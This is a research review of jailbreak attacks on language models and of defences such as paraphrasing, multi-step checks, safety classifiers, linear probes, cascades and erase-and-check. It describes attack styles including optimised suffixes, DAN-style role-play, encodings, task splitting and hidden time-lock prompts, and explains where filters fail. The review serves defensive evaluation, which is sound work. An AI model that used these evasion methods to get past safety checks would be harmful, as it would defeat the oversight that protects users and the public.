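# Paraphrasing, multi-step checks and safety models as jailbreak defences: what they cost and where they fail to generalise

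## Jailbreak attacks, three kinds of defence, and how both are measured

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, such as weapons instructions or help with a fraud. Users were sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared. Developers and academic researchers have since built defences that are separate from the training of the *target model*, the model that answers the user. One common defence uses a model to reword the user's message before it reaches the target model. Another checks the request or the answer in several steps. A third adds a separate model trained for safety, which either labels text as allowed or harmful, or steers what the target model writes. Each defence adds computation or delay, or turns away some harmless requests, and each stops some attacks better than others.

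*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts from a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse, and sends a disguised version, $P_j$, instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The test uses the original request because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

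### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most influential explanation of why jailbreaks work, and proposes two causes. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or producing very unlikely text. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it, so a model can understand kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 built on these two ideas worked for all 32 requests drawn from the developers' safety tests.

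Those models are no longer current, but the problem remains. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic model without added safeguards refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts. There is also some newer evidence for *mismatched generalisation*, though it comes from AI agents that carry out tasks, not from chat. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models that learned to imitate a safe teacher with models that learned from one that ignored safety. Both did about equally well on tasks seen in training, but the safe behaviour carried over considerably less well to new tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that training may never make a model totally robust to jailbreaks.

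Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small checker in front of a very capable model is vulnerable to attacks that the model can decode but the checker can't. The defences described below therefore face a trade-off between covering more attacks and using less compute.

### What an attack changes in the prompt

An *attack style* is a family of jailbreaks that disguise a request in the same way. Surveys classify jailbreaks differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues, for example, count seven types and sort borderline cases by their main mechanism. But six styles cover most of what researchers test.

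*Machine-optimised suffixes* leave the request unchanged and append a string chosen by an algorithm. The standard method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to swap tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, until a refusal becomes unlikely. The search takes a lot of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, allowed the attack 513,000 model evaluations to produce suffixes of 20 tokens. The result usually looks like gibberish, which makes it easy to detect and fragile. Suffixes found on open models have nonetheless worked on closed ones.

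*Fluent rewrites* come from a second language model, which rephrases the request in ordinary prose, checks the target model's response, and tries again. PAIR and TAP are the usual test cases; a related method, PAP, recasts the request as a persuasive appeal. These prompts read like ordinary text, so a defence that works by breaking up strange strings has little effect on them.

*Role-play and templates* wrap the request in a story, a persona or a set of invented rules. The best-known example, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), circulated on social media in many versions. The same template can be reused for many requests, and software such as GPTFuzzer mutates existing templates to produce new ones.

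*Encodings and rare languages* are the clearest example of mismatched generalisation. These attacks keep the content of a request but put it into a cipher, a computer encoding or a language that safety training covers thinly, such as Zulu.

*Many-turn conversations* start innocently and move gradually towards the harmful request. Each message may look harmless on its own, so a check that reads messages one at a time can miss the attack.

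*Splitting a task* means breaking a request into parts that look harmless on their own, which the target model or the attacker then puts together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that scatters the parts through a long, otherwise ordinary text. Attackers often also disguise the answer so that an output filter doesn't recognise it either.

Attackers can combine all of these styles. A *universal jailbreak* can use any of them. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields detailed, specific answers. They worry about it more than about one-off successes because a novice attempting a long technical process would need many correct answers.

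### One harmless request through three defences

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products she should never store together. The question is a fair test of a defence because it is harmless but concerns dangerous chemicals. Without a defence, the target model answers it in a single call.

A *paraphrasing defence* first sends the user's question to another model to be reworded, and the target model receives only the rewording. This adds one model call before generation. The paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of an ordinary question but not reproduce an optimised suffix exactly enough for it to work. Jain and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited its output to 100 tokens. The paraphraser sometimes refused a harmful request itself, which added a second barrier. It also occasionally answered a harmless question instead of rewording it, so the target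 model received an answer in place of the question. A related defence makes several altered copies of the prompt, has the target model respond to each, and decides by comparing the responses or taking a vote. SmoothLLM does this with random character changes and SemanticSmooth with paraphrases and other rewrites, so the target model's computation grows with the number of copies.

*Multi-step evaluation* checks the request or the answer without changing the user's wording. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe several versions in another *SoK*, on external defences or "guardrails". SelfDefend works before generation: a model summarises the user's intent, then assesses whether the request is a jailbreak. Self Defense asks a language model whether the finished answer is harmful, so the user waits for the whole answer and then for the check. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes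 a more elaborate design that turns the request into a structured outline, rebuilds a request from the outline alone, and compares the two. If the original request hid its content in an unusual format, some of that content should be lost in the rebuilding. A separate check reads the original for harmful intent. Both checks run while the target model is writing, and the system holds back the answer until they finish.

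A *safety expert model* can act at any of these points. As a *safety classifier*, it labels text. An input classifier such as Llama Guard can check the question about cleaning products before the target model reads it. An output classifier can score the answer token by token and stop it midway, as in the system of Sharma and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question and so has a better chance of recognising a disguised reply. If the chemical names push the score over the threshold, the system either wrongly refuses the user's question or sends it to a less capable model, which is called a *fallback*.

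*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a steering method that sends the question both to the target model and to a copy fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. For the first few tokens of the answer, the system shifts the target model's token probabilities towards those of the safety-tuned copy. The target model then continues alone. Both models would start to answer the cleaning question, so the shift should change little. With a jailbreak, their probabilities would diverge, and the shift makes the opening of a refusal more likely. The method needs access to the token probabilities of both models, so an outside customer of a closed model usually cannot add it.

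Two techniques reduce the compute that classifiers need. A *linear probe* is a very small classifier that turns a weighted sum of the target model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each token) into a harmfulness score. The target model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no work, but only whoever runs the model can install one. A *cascade* runs a check that takes little compute on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a check that takes more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, the first check sent about a tenth of traffic onwards.

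### The measures

*Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. The *judge* is the person or program that decides which attempts succeeded. *AutoJailbreak* (2024) distinguishes judges that match keywords (typically stock refusal phrases), trained classifiers, and language models prompted to give a verdict. The choice of judge can change the measured rate a great deal. A keyword judge can count nonsense as a success because it contains no apology. Wei and colleagues required an answer on the right topic but did not score its accuracy. Anthropic's researchers grade answers against a list of expected technical points and count an answer as harmful if it earns at least half the score of a model without safeguards. They use this stricter standard because disguising a request can make the target model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude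 Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one obfuscating attack and to 32% under another.

Even a good judge usually returns only yes or no, which *AlcaTRAz* (2026) argues hides how gradually a model's safeguards can fail. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that benchmarks report success for a single answering model and a single judge. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers name the same attack.

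*Defence success rate* is, in its plain form, the complement: if 10% of attacks succeed, the defence success rate is 90%. Xu, Hu and colleagues give the same name to a different quantity, the relative reduction

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. If 40% of attacks worked before and 10% work now, the relative figure is 75%, not 90%. The plain complement credits the defence with every refusal that the target model would have made by itself. Wang and colleagues separate the two contributions in another way, by also reporting how many attacks pass the guardrail, whatever the target model then does with them.

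Neither rate suits human red-teaming, where hired attackers send thousands of exploratory messages to find one method that works. Cunningham and colleagues instead count serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries and report how many hours it took to find them.

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks or diverts. It depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses a curated set of instructions and two collections closer to what real users send. A defence tuned on the curated set may behave quite differently on the other two. Companies often report the share of live traffic that a classifier flags or refuses, which is close to a false positive rate only if nearly all of that traffic is harmless.

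Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag those above a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. But a deployed system needs a threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the one its operator picked.

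*Latency* is the extra waiting time. Wang and colleagues calculate it as the average response time with the defence minus the time without it. In a chat product, the delay before the first word also matters, and a defence that must see the complete answer prevents the product from showing it word by word. *Compute overhead* is the extra computation as a percentage of what the undefended model uses. Low latency doesn't always mean low compute overhead. In Yin and colleagues' parallel design, much of the delay overlaps with the time the target model spends writing, but every call still uses computation.

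*Loss of answer quality* is the change in the model's score on ordinary tasks once the defence is in place. It reflects harm that the false positive rate misses, such as when a paraphraser drops a detail from a long question and the model answers something the user didn't ask. It also shows when a defence scores as robust only because it always returns safe, uninformative text, a problem Xu, Hu and colleagues warn about.

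### Known, held-out and adapted attacks

All these numbers depend on where the attacks came from. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises testers for reusing a fixed set of published jailbreaks that worked on some earlier model, which it describes as common practice. A good score on such a set shows that the defence stops those prompts, but the developer may have trained or tuned on them or on similar ones, and the target model may have learnt to refuse them without the defence.

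Tests on held-out material are more demanding, but "held out" can mean several things. If a developer shuffles nine collections of jailbreaks together and sets a slice aside, each test prompt is new, but the training data includes others from the same collection. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) runs that test and also a harder one, training on four sources and testing on five others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) leaves out one whole dataset at a time and finds that ordinary shuffling had inflated the AUROC of its linear probes by 8 to 16.5 points on a scale of 100. Many of the features the probes relied on were signs of a particular dataset rather than of harm.

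A new dataset may still use disguises that the defence has already seen. To test a defence on a *held-out attack style*, testers have to exclude a whole way of disguising requests, such as all encodings, from both training and tuning. They also have to vary the underlying requests. *Beyond AUROC* examined a published set of suffix attacks whose prompts shared one underlying request, so a detector could do well by recognising that request without learning anything about suffixes. To fix this, it used a set with 850 different requests.

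An *adapted attack* is designed to beat a particular defence. An attacker who knows that prompts are paraphrased before they reach the target model will look for ones that still work after rewording, and an attacker facing a classifier will optimise prompts to get past it. Both can also use the published jailbreaks, so a competent attacker should succeed at least as often as the fixed set does. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that paraphrasing stopped nearly all fixed suffixes but gave much less protection against attacks adapted to it. The gap also appears in *prompt injection*, where the hostile instructions come from material the model reads, such as a web page, rather than from the user. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the strongest attack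 on each of several defences. On one small model, the average was 22% for fixed attacks and 42% for adapted ones.

A low success rate under adapted attack still depends on the attacker's access and budget. An attacker with *white-box* access can inspect the defence's parameters, while a *black-box* attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that testers should limit the number of model evaluations an attacker can use, because optimising text then took so much computation that requiring even more counted as protection. That limit doesn't constrain people searching by hand, who don't need the optimiser, so *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends including human attackers in any full evaluation of a defence.

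## What calculation and proof show about cost and coverage

Some facts about a defence follow from its design, whichever attacks a tester chooses. Counting model calls gives its running cost, and elementary probability shows how small error rates add up over many requests or several checks. One defence, *erase-and-check*, has been proven to catch every attack of a certain kind. Other proofs establish limits on what any filter can achieve.

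### Compute per request

Let $g$ be the computation the target model needs to answer one request, $p$ the computation needed to write a paraphrase, and $c$ the computation needed for one check by a classifier or a prompted language model. In a cascade, the first check uses less computation, $c_1$, and escalates a share $e$ of traffic to a second check that uses more, $c_2$.

| Defence | Compute per request |
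|---|---|
| None | $g$ |
| One paraphrase | $g + p$ |
| Vote over $N$ altered copies | $Ng$, plus the cost of altering the copies |
| $k$ checks | $g + kc$ |
| Cascade | $g + c_1 + e\,c_2$ |

Suppose $g$ is 100 units of compute. Voting over ten copies takes 1,000 units, a 900% overhead, unless the system cuts most of the ten answers short. Three checks at 6 units each add 18%. A cascade whose first check takes 2 units and whose second takes 6 adds 2.6% if it escalates a tenth of traffic. One of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built had roughly these proportions. By the formula, the first check uses 2/2.6, or 77%, of the cascade's compute, which matches the share they report.

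So once $e$ is small, escalating even less traffic saves little computation. To save more, the operator needs a first check that takes less computation, which is the argument for using linear probes. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

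The compute needed to paraphrase a user's message depends on the length of the message, not the length of the answer. Rewording a one-line question takes a small fraction of $g$, but rewording a long pasted document can take more compute than answering a question about it.

The share $e$ isn't fixed either, because an attacker can raise it by flooding the service with suspicious prompts. At $e = 1$ the cascade costs more than the expensive check alone. The cascade also misses any attack that the cheap check doesn't escalate. If the cheap check escalates 98% of attacks and the expensive check catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the cheap check's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming.

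### What has to finish before the answer starts

Two defences with the same compute overhead can keep the user waiting for very different times. A target model behind a paraphraser can't begin its answer until the paraphraser has written its last word, because the rewording is the target model's input and a late "not" could reverse the question. Suppose the rewording takes 0.8 seconds and the target model then needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first word. The user waits for the sum:

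$$t_{\text{paraphrase}} + t_{\text{first word}} = 1.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

An input classifier reads the same message as the target model, so both can start at once. If the classifier needs 0.2 seconds, the user waits only for the slower of the two:

$$\max(t_{\text{classifier}},\, t_{\text{first word}}) = 0.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

Running the classifier and the target model in parallel wastes some computation, because the system discards whatever the target model has written when the classifier blocks a request. The waste is small if the classifier blocks well under 1% of traffic.

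Checks on the answer can also run while the model is writing it. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues scores tokens in batches as they appear. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

The copies in a vote can run in parallel, so the user waits for the slowest one, while the operator pays for all of them. The steps of a check must run in order when one uses the output of another, as when a model summarises the user's intent and then judges the summary. The whole sequence can still run alongside the target model.

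### How error rates add up

If a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.4%, it will catch 95 attacks, miss 5, and wrongly flag about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 2.3% of the flagged requests are harmful, even though both error rates seem low. The false positive rate is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic.

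Better detection barely changes the ratio of false alarms to catches. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% adds four catches, whereas halving the false positive rate removes 2,000 false alarms. If all errors of the same kind do equal damage, then at 42 false alarms per catch, blocking is worthwhile only when one successful attack does more than 42 times the damage of one wrongly refused request. It is easy to argue that help with a biological weapon does that much damage, but hard to argue that a rude joke does. A fallback that gives flagged users a weaker answer instead of none lowers the threshold, because each false alarm then does less damage.

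Now take one determined attacker whose attempts each succeed 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87,$$

and it passes one half at the 35th try. To keep it below 10% over 100 tries, the defence would have to push the success rate per attempt down to about 0.1%.

Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier always gives the same prompt the same score, resending a blocked prompt gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula predicts. The operator can limit the number of attempts by closing an account after repeated flags. The attacker also has to recognise a correct answer, which is difficult for a novice.

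Adding checks has a price as well. Suppose five independent checks each have a false positive rate of 1%, and any one of them can block a request. They wrongly block

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

of harmless requests, or about 49,000 in a million. In return they should miss very few attacks. If each check alone misses 20%, all five together miss $0.2^5$, or 0.03%.

The second calculation is less trustworthy because checkers often share blind spots. Suppose 15% of all attacks use an encoding that none of the five checkers can interpret. Each checker still misses 20% of attacks overall, but only the remaining 5 percentage points are independent mistakes. Two checkers together miss about 15.3% of attacks, and five miss 15.0%. The second checker therefore provides nearly all the benefit, while the other three mostly add false alarms. Shared errors on harmless requests limit the increase in false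 alarms. If the same chemical names trigger all five checkers, the combined false positive rate stays closer to 1% than to 4.9%.

Some evidence suggests that a linear probe complements an external classifier better than a second external classifier does. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain weapons-related information, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them had trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with an external classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining two external classifiers. The correlation between scores doesn't show how often two checkers missed the same attack, so it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates.

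### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence that uses many checks in order to get a mathematical guarantee, or *certificate*. It needs a filter that labels a text harmful or safe, and a number $d$, the most tokens it will erase. In its simplest form, against attacks that append a suffix, it works as follows:

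1. Run the filter on the whole prompt. If the filter flags it, stop and label the prompt harmful.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Then do the same with the last two tokens erased, and so on up to $d$.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, label the original prompt harmful. Otherwise label it safe.

The reason it works is short. Suppose the filter flags a plain harmful request $P$, and an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. When the procedure has erased exactly as many tokens as $\alpha$ contains, what remains is $P$ itself, and the filter flags it. The attacker's choice of suffix makes no difference, and neither does knowing exactly how the defence works. Writing 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, the theorem for a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests is

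$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d.$$

The defence detects at least as many harmful requests with suffixes as the filter detects without them. A tester can therefore find the guaranteed rate by running the filter on plain harmful requests, without any attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, an open language model that they prompted to act as a judge, flagged 92% of 520 plain requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. Without erasing, DistilBERT missed every harmful request that carried an optimised 20-token suffix.

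Letting a single flag decide gives a stronger guarantee than a majority vote over the same shortened versions, which Kumar and colleagues also considered. Every appended token adds one version that still contains part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter passes all of those. A vote therefore can't certify suffixes longer than about half of $d$. Erasing up to 20 tokens, for example, would protect against suffixes of at most 10. SmoothLLM also uses a vote, but it has a different guarantee, which depends on how easily random edits break a suffix.

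A single-flag rule offers no guarantee for harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues accept this because few people have a reason to alter a harmless prompt so that a model will refuse it. But the rule also produces false positives when there is no attacker. Deleting "never" from the question about which cleaning products never to store together makes it ask which ones to store together, and an overly sensitive filter might flag that. If each of 21 checks had an independent false positive rate of 1%, the procedure would block 19% of harmless prompts.

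In the suffix experiments, the actual figure was about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. One likely reason is that the versions overlap heavily, so the filter tends to judge them alike. DistilBERT had also trained on shortened harmless prompts labelled "safe". However, the test prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them, and they asked about topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie, not dangerous chemicals.

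#### How the number of checks grows

Erasing up to 20 tokens from the end takes 21 checks, including the one on the whole prompt. If the attacker may insert one continuous block anywhere, the procedure has to try every starting point and every length, which for a 50-token prompt means 811 checks. If the attacker may scatter tokens through the prompt, it has to try every subset. Erasing any 3 or fewer of 50 tokens takes

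$$\binom{50}{0} + \binom{50}{1} + \binom{50}{2} + \binom{50}{3} = 1 + 50 + 1{,}225 + 19{,}600 = 20{,}876$$

checks. For any 20 or fewer, the number is above 100 trillion. Prompt length matters too: with 1,000 tokens, three scattered insertions already require about 167 million checks. The procedure stops at the first flag, but a harmless prompt normally raises none, so ordinary users cause the full cost.

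The timings from 2023 follow the same pattern. With DistilBERT on one data-centre graphics processor, protecting against a single inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Protecting against scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds for two tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. The prompts averaged only about 14 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues also tested versions that need less computation but give up the guarantee. A random version checked 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of requests with optimised 20-token suffixes. A greedy version caught 94% by erasing, in each of nine rounds, the token whose removal most raised the harmfulness score. But the attack algorithm had optimised those suffixes against the DistilBERT filter alone, so the results don't show how well either version would withstand suffixes optimised against its full procedure.

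#### Which attacks the certificate covers

The certificate covers only tokens that an attacker adds to a request the filter already flags. If the attacker instead rewords the request as a polite paraphrase, puts it in cipher or translates it into Zulu, erasing tokens can't recover the original, and the filter has to recognise the new wording by itself. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

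In principle, the guarantee extends to role-play templates that wrap a story around an unchanged request, because the story is only added text. However, $d$ would have to be as large as the story, and text on both sides of the request counts as two insertions. The certificate does not cover a task split over several conversations, because no single prompt contains the harmful request. In practice, it gives a strong guarantee only against machine-optimised suffixes up to a fixed length, one of the narrowest attack styles.

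### Limits on judging meaning

Erase-and-check relies on the filter's judgement of plain text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments, each based on different assumptions, that no filter can make that judgement correctly every time.

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, limits how well a filter can judge requests and answers that contain computer programs. It covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property. "Behaves as malware" is such a property, so no filter can sort all programs correctly into malware and harmless code.

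The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't apply to real computers with bounded inputs and outputs. It also rules out only a filter that catches all malware and never blocks a harmless program. A filter that blocked every program would let no malware through, but it would be useless to programmers.

Their next argument does hold for texts of bounded length. Suppose the user can tell the model to encode its answer by any reversible rule, and the filter receives only the encoded answer. A filter that judges meaning should block an encoded harmful answer, because the user can decode it. But for any text the filter might permit, some reversible rule turns a forbidden answer into exactly that text. A filter without access to the user's rule can't exclude this possibility, so to be consistent it must permit everything or nothing.

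The proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues note that models in 2023 often made mistakes even in arithmetic, though they expected tools that run code to solve this problem. The proof also assumes that the filter never sees the request. They acknowledge that their strict result doesn't apply to a filter that considers both the request and the answer, as an exchange classifier does. An operator can also block answers that look like ciphertext, but this would affect some people who have honest reasons to ask for it.

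The argument with the most practical bite is about splitting a task. Glukhov and colleagues write a harmful text as

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n),$$

where each part $e_i$ is harmless on its own and $S$ is the plan for putting the parts together. The user requests each part in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, whose individual functions can all be ordinary code. Every check on a single conversation may be correct, and the user still ends up with the harmful program.

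A perfectly obedient model could leak any text even if it were allowed only two different answers, provided no input filter blocks the instructions. At one bit per conversation and eight bits per character, leaking 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations.

How much this matters depends on whether the attacker knows the plan for combining the parts. Any useful model will output the letters of the alphabet, but they only help someone who already knows what to spell. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to make and the plan is easy to find. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring that links a user's conversations would weaken the attack, which depends on keeping the parts in separate contexts.

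In their survey of open problems, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar, Saparov and colleagues cite this argument as one reason for caution about defences placed around a model. They still consider checking the output a very strong baseline wherever a model can easily recognise a harmful answer.

### Limits on filters weaker than the model

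A practical filter has to use little compute, which suggests a different kind of limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove a version of Wei and colleagues' point about small checkers in front of capable models.

Their main proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a problem that takes a set amount of computation to solve and that extra processors can't speed up. The classic design asks for

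$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in a row.

The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. Language models write by choosing at random among likely next words, so the attacker can use these bits to make the choices, which produces a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The target model in the proof recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. If the filter can't run for $t$ steps, it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must pass both or block both.

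The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter must run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. Most importantly, the theorem proves only that *some* model has this weakness, in this case one built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what they contain. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before, citing the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had looked like a theoretical edge case. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those programs were already in use, whereas nobody is known to have deployed a model like the one in the proof.

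Further theorems show that even a filter more powerful than the model fails if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model publishes a key for attackers to use, but both cases require the model to collude with the attacker. Another theorem, about filters on answers, holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but only for harm that is computationally hard to recognise in the text.

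The theorem closest to paraphrasing concerns filters that rewrite prompts. It starts from *watermarks*, hidden statistical marks that let a developer prove that its model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a harmful instruction that survives them too, again with a specially built target model. The theorem does not cover a paraphraser that changes the text more than the watermark can withstand. Much cruder instructions can also survive rewording. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), three attacks not adapted to the defence had success rates between 18% and 77% against paraphrasing.

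The main theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the target model, but in the cost model such a filter's cost $c$ would be close to $g$, an overhead of about 100%. Ball and colleagues add that a developer with such a filter might as well use it in place of the untrusted model.

A cascade doesn't avoid the problem, because if the first, lighter check can't distinguish a hidden attack from ordinary text, it won't escalate the attack to the check that uses more compute. Linear probes fall outside the main theorem because they read the target model's internals, and Glukhov and colleagues also leave methods of this kind out of their analysis. This doesn't prove that probes work, but a model has to decode a hidden request before it can act on it, so a probe may be able to read the decoded version.

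Neither set of results gives an attack success rate for ordinary attackers, who face commercial models that nobody built to solve hidden puzzles. Under their assumptions, the proofs rule out a guarantee against every possible attack. They are compatible with a filter that stops 99% of the jailbreaks people actually try and with one that stops half, so estimating that share requires experiments.

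## Experiments on rewriting the user's input

Rewriting the user's input should stop far more machine-optimised suffixes than fluent attacks such as role-play or persuasive appeals. A suffix depends on its exact tokens, so it should fail if a paraphraser rewords it or leaves it out, whereas a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning that a fluent attack depends on.

Four papers from 2023 and 2024 tested this defence on the chat models of the time, mainly Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Their success rates are now out of date, but the defence still seems weak against attacks written in readable text, judging by the 2025 Gemini tests mentioned earlier.

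### A single paraphrase

Jain and colleagues optimised suffixes on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and also tested them on a third, Alpaca-7B. GPT-3.5 paraphrased every prompt before it reached the target model. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| Target model | With suffix, no defence | With suffix, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
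| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing lowered the rate at which Vicuna and Guanaco answered disguised harmful requests to roughly the rate for plain ones. It could hardly lower it further, because it removes the disguise but relies on the target model to refuse. Alpaca answered 95% of plain harmful requests, so there were few refusals to restore. The small improvement on Alpaca came from requests that GPT-3.5 refused to paraphrase.

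Jain and colleagues measured how much paraphrasing lowers answer quality with AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. Scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. They suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts containing worked examples for the model to imitate. They suggested paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags, so that a false alarm would give the user a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

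One such detector is a *perplexity filter*, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Jain and colleagues set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with suffixes on each of five models. It also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% when it checked the text in ten-token windows.

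The same filter is a poor defence against fluent prompts. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that it reduced the success rate of PAIR's fluent rewrites only from 82% to 81% on Vicuna and from 50% to 43% on GPT-4. But on GPT-3.5 the rate fell from 76% to 15%, so some of PAIR's prompts evidently contained unusual text.

*Retokenisation* keeps the user's text but splits words into smaller pieces for the target model, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying". In Jain and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but raised it from 70% to 78% on Falcon. It also seems to have weakened Vicuna's refusals, since plain harmful requests succeeded 11% of the time instead of 6%. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell by about 12%, so retokenisation reduced quality about as much as paraphrasing did and gave much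 less protection.

### When the paraphraser can read the suffix

In most of Jain and colleagues' cases, GPT-3.5 left out the gibberish and restated the harmful request plainly. A paraphraser may also turn the gibberish into meaningful text. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna paraphrase 100 harmful prompts with GCG suffixes. In 83 of the paraphrases, the suffix became a recognisable instruction, most often to give the answer in a certain format or as computer code. Less often, the instruction was to change tone, adopt a role or use another language. In the remaining 17, the suffix disappeared.

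Vicuna might have invented these instructions, so Ji and colleagues ran a test with human raters. Each rater saw one of Vicuna's answers and two paraphrases, made from the same harmful request with different suffixes. The raters matched the answer to the correct paraphrase 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The gibberish therefore carried some meaning for Vicuna, and the paraphrase preserved part of it.

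The rewording passes on the attacker's trick in plain language, which could have defeated the defence, but most attacks still failed. When Ji and colleagues took a vote over ten Vicuna paraphrases, only 12% of the GCG attacks that had beaten the undefended model got through. The most likely reason is that the rewording also made the harmful request plain enough for the target model to recognise.

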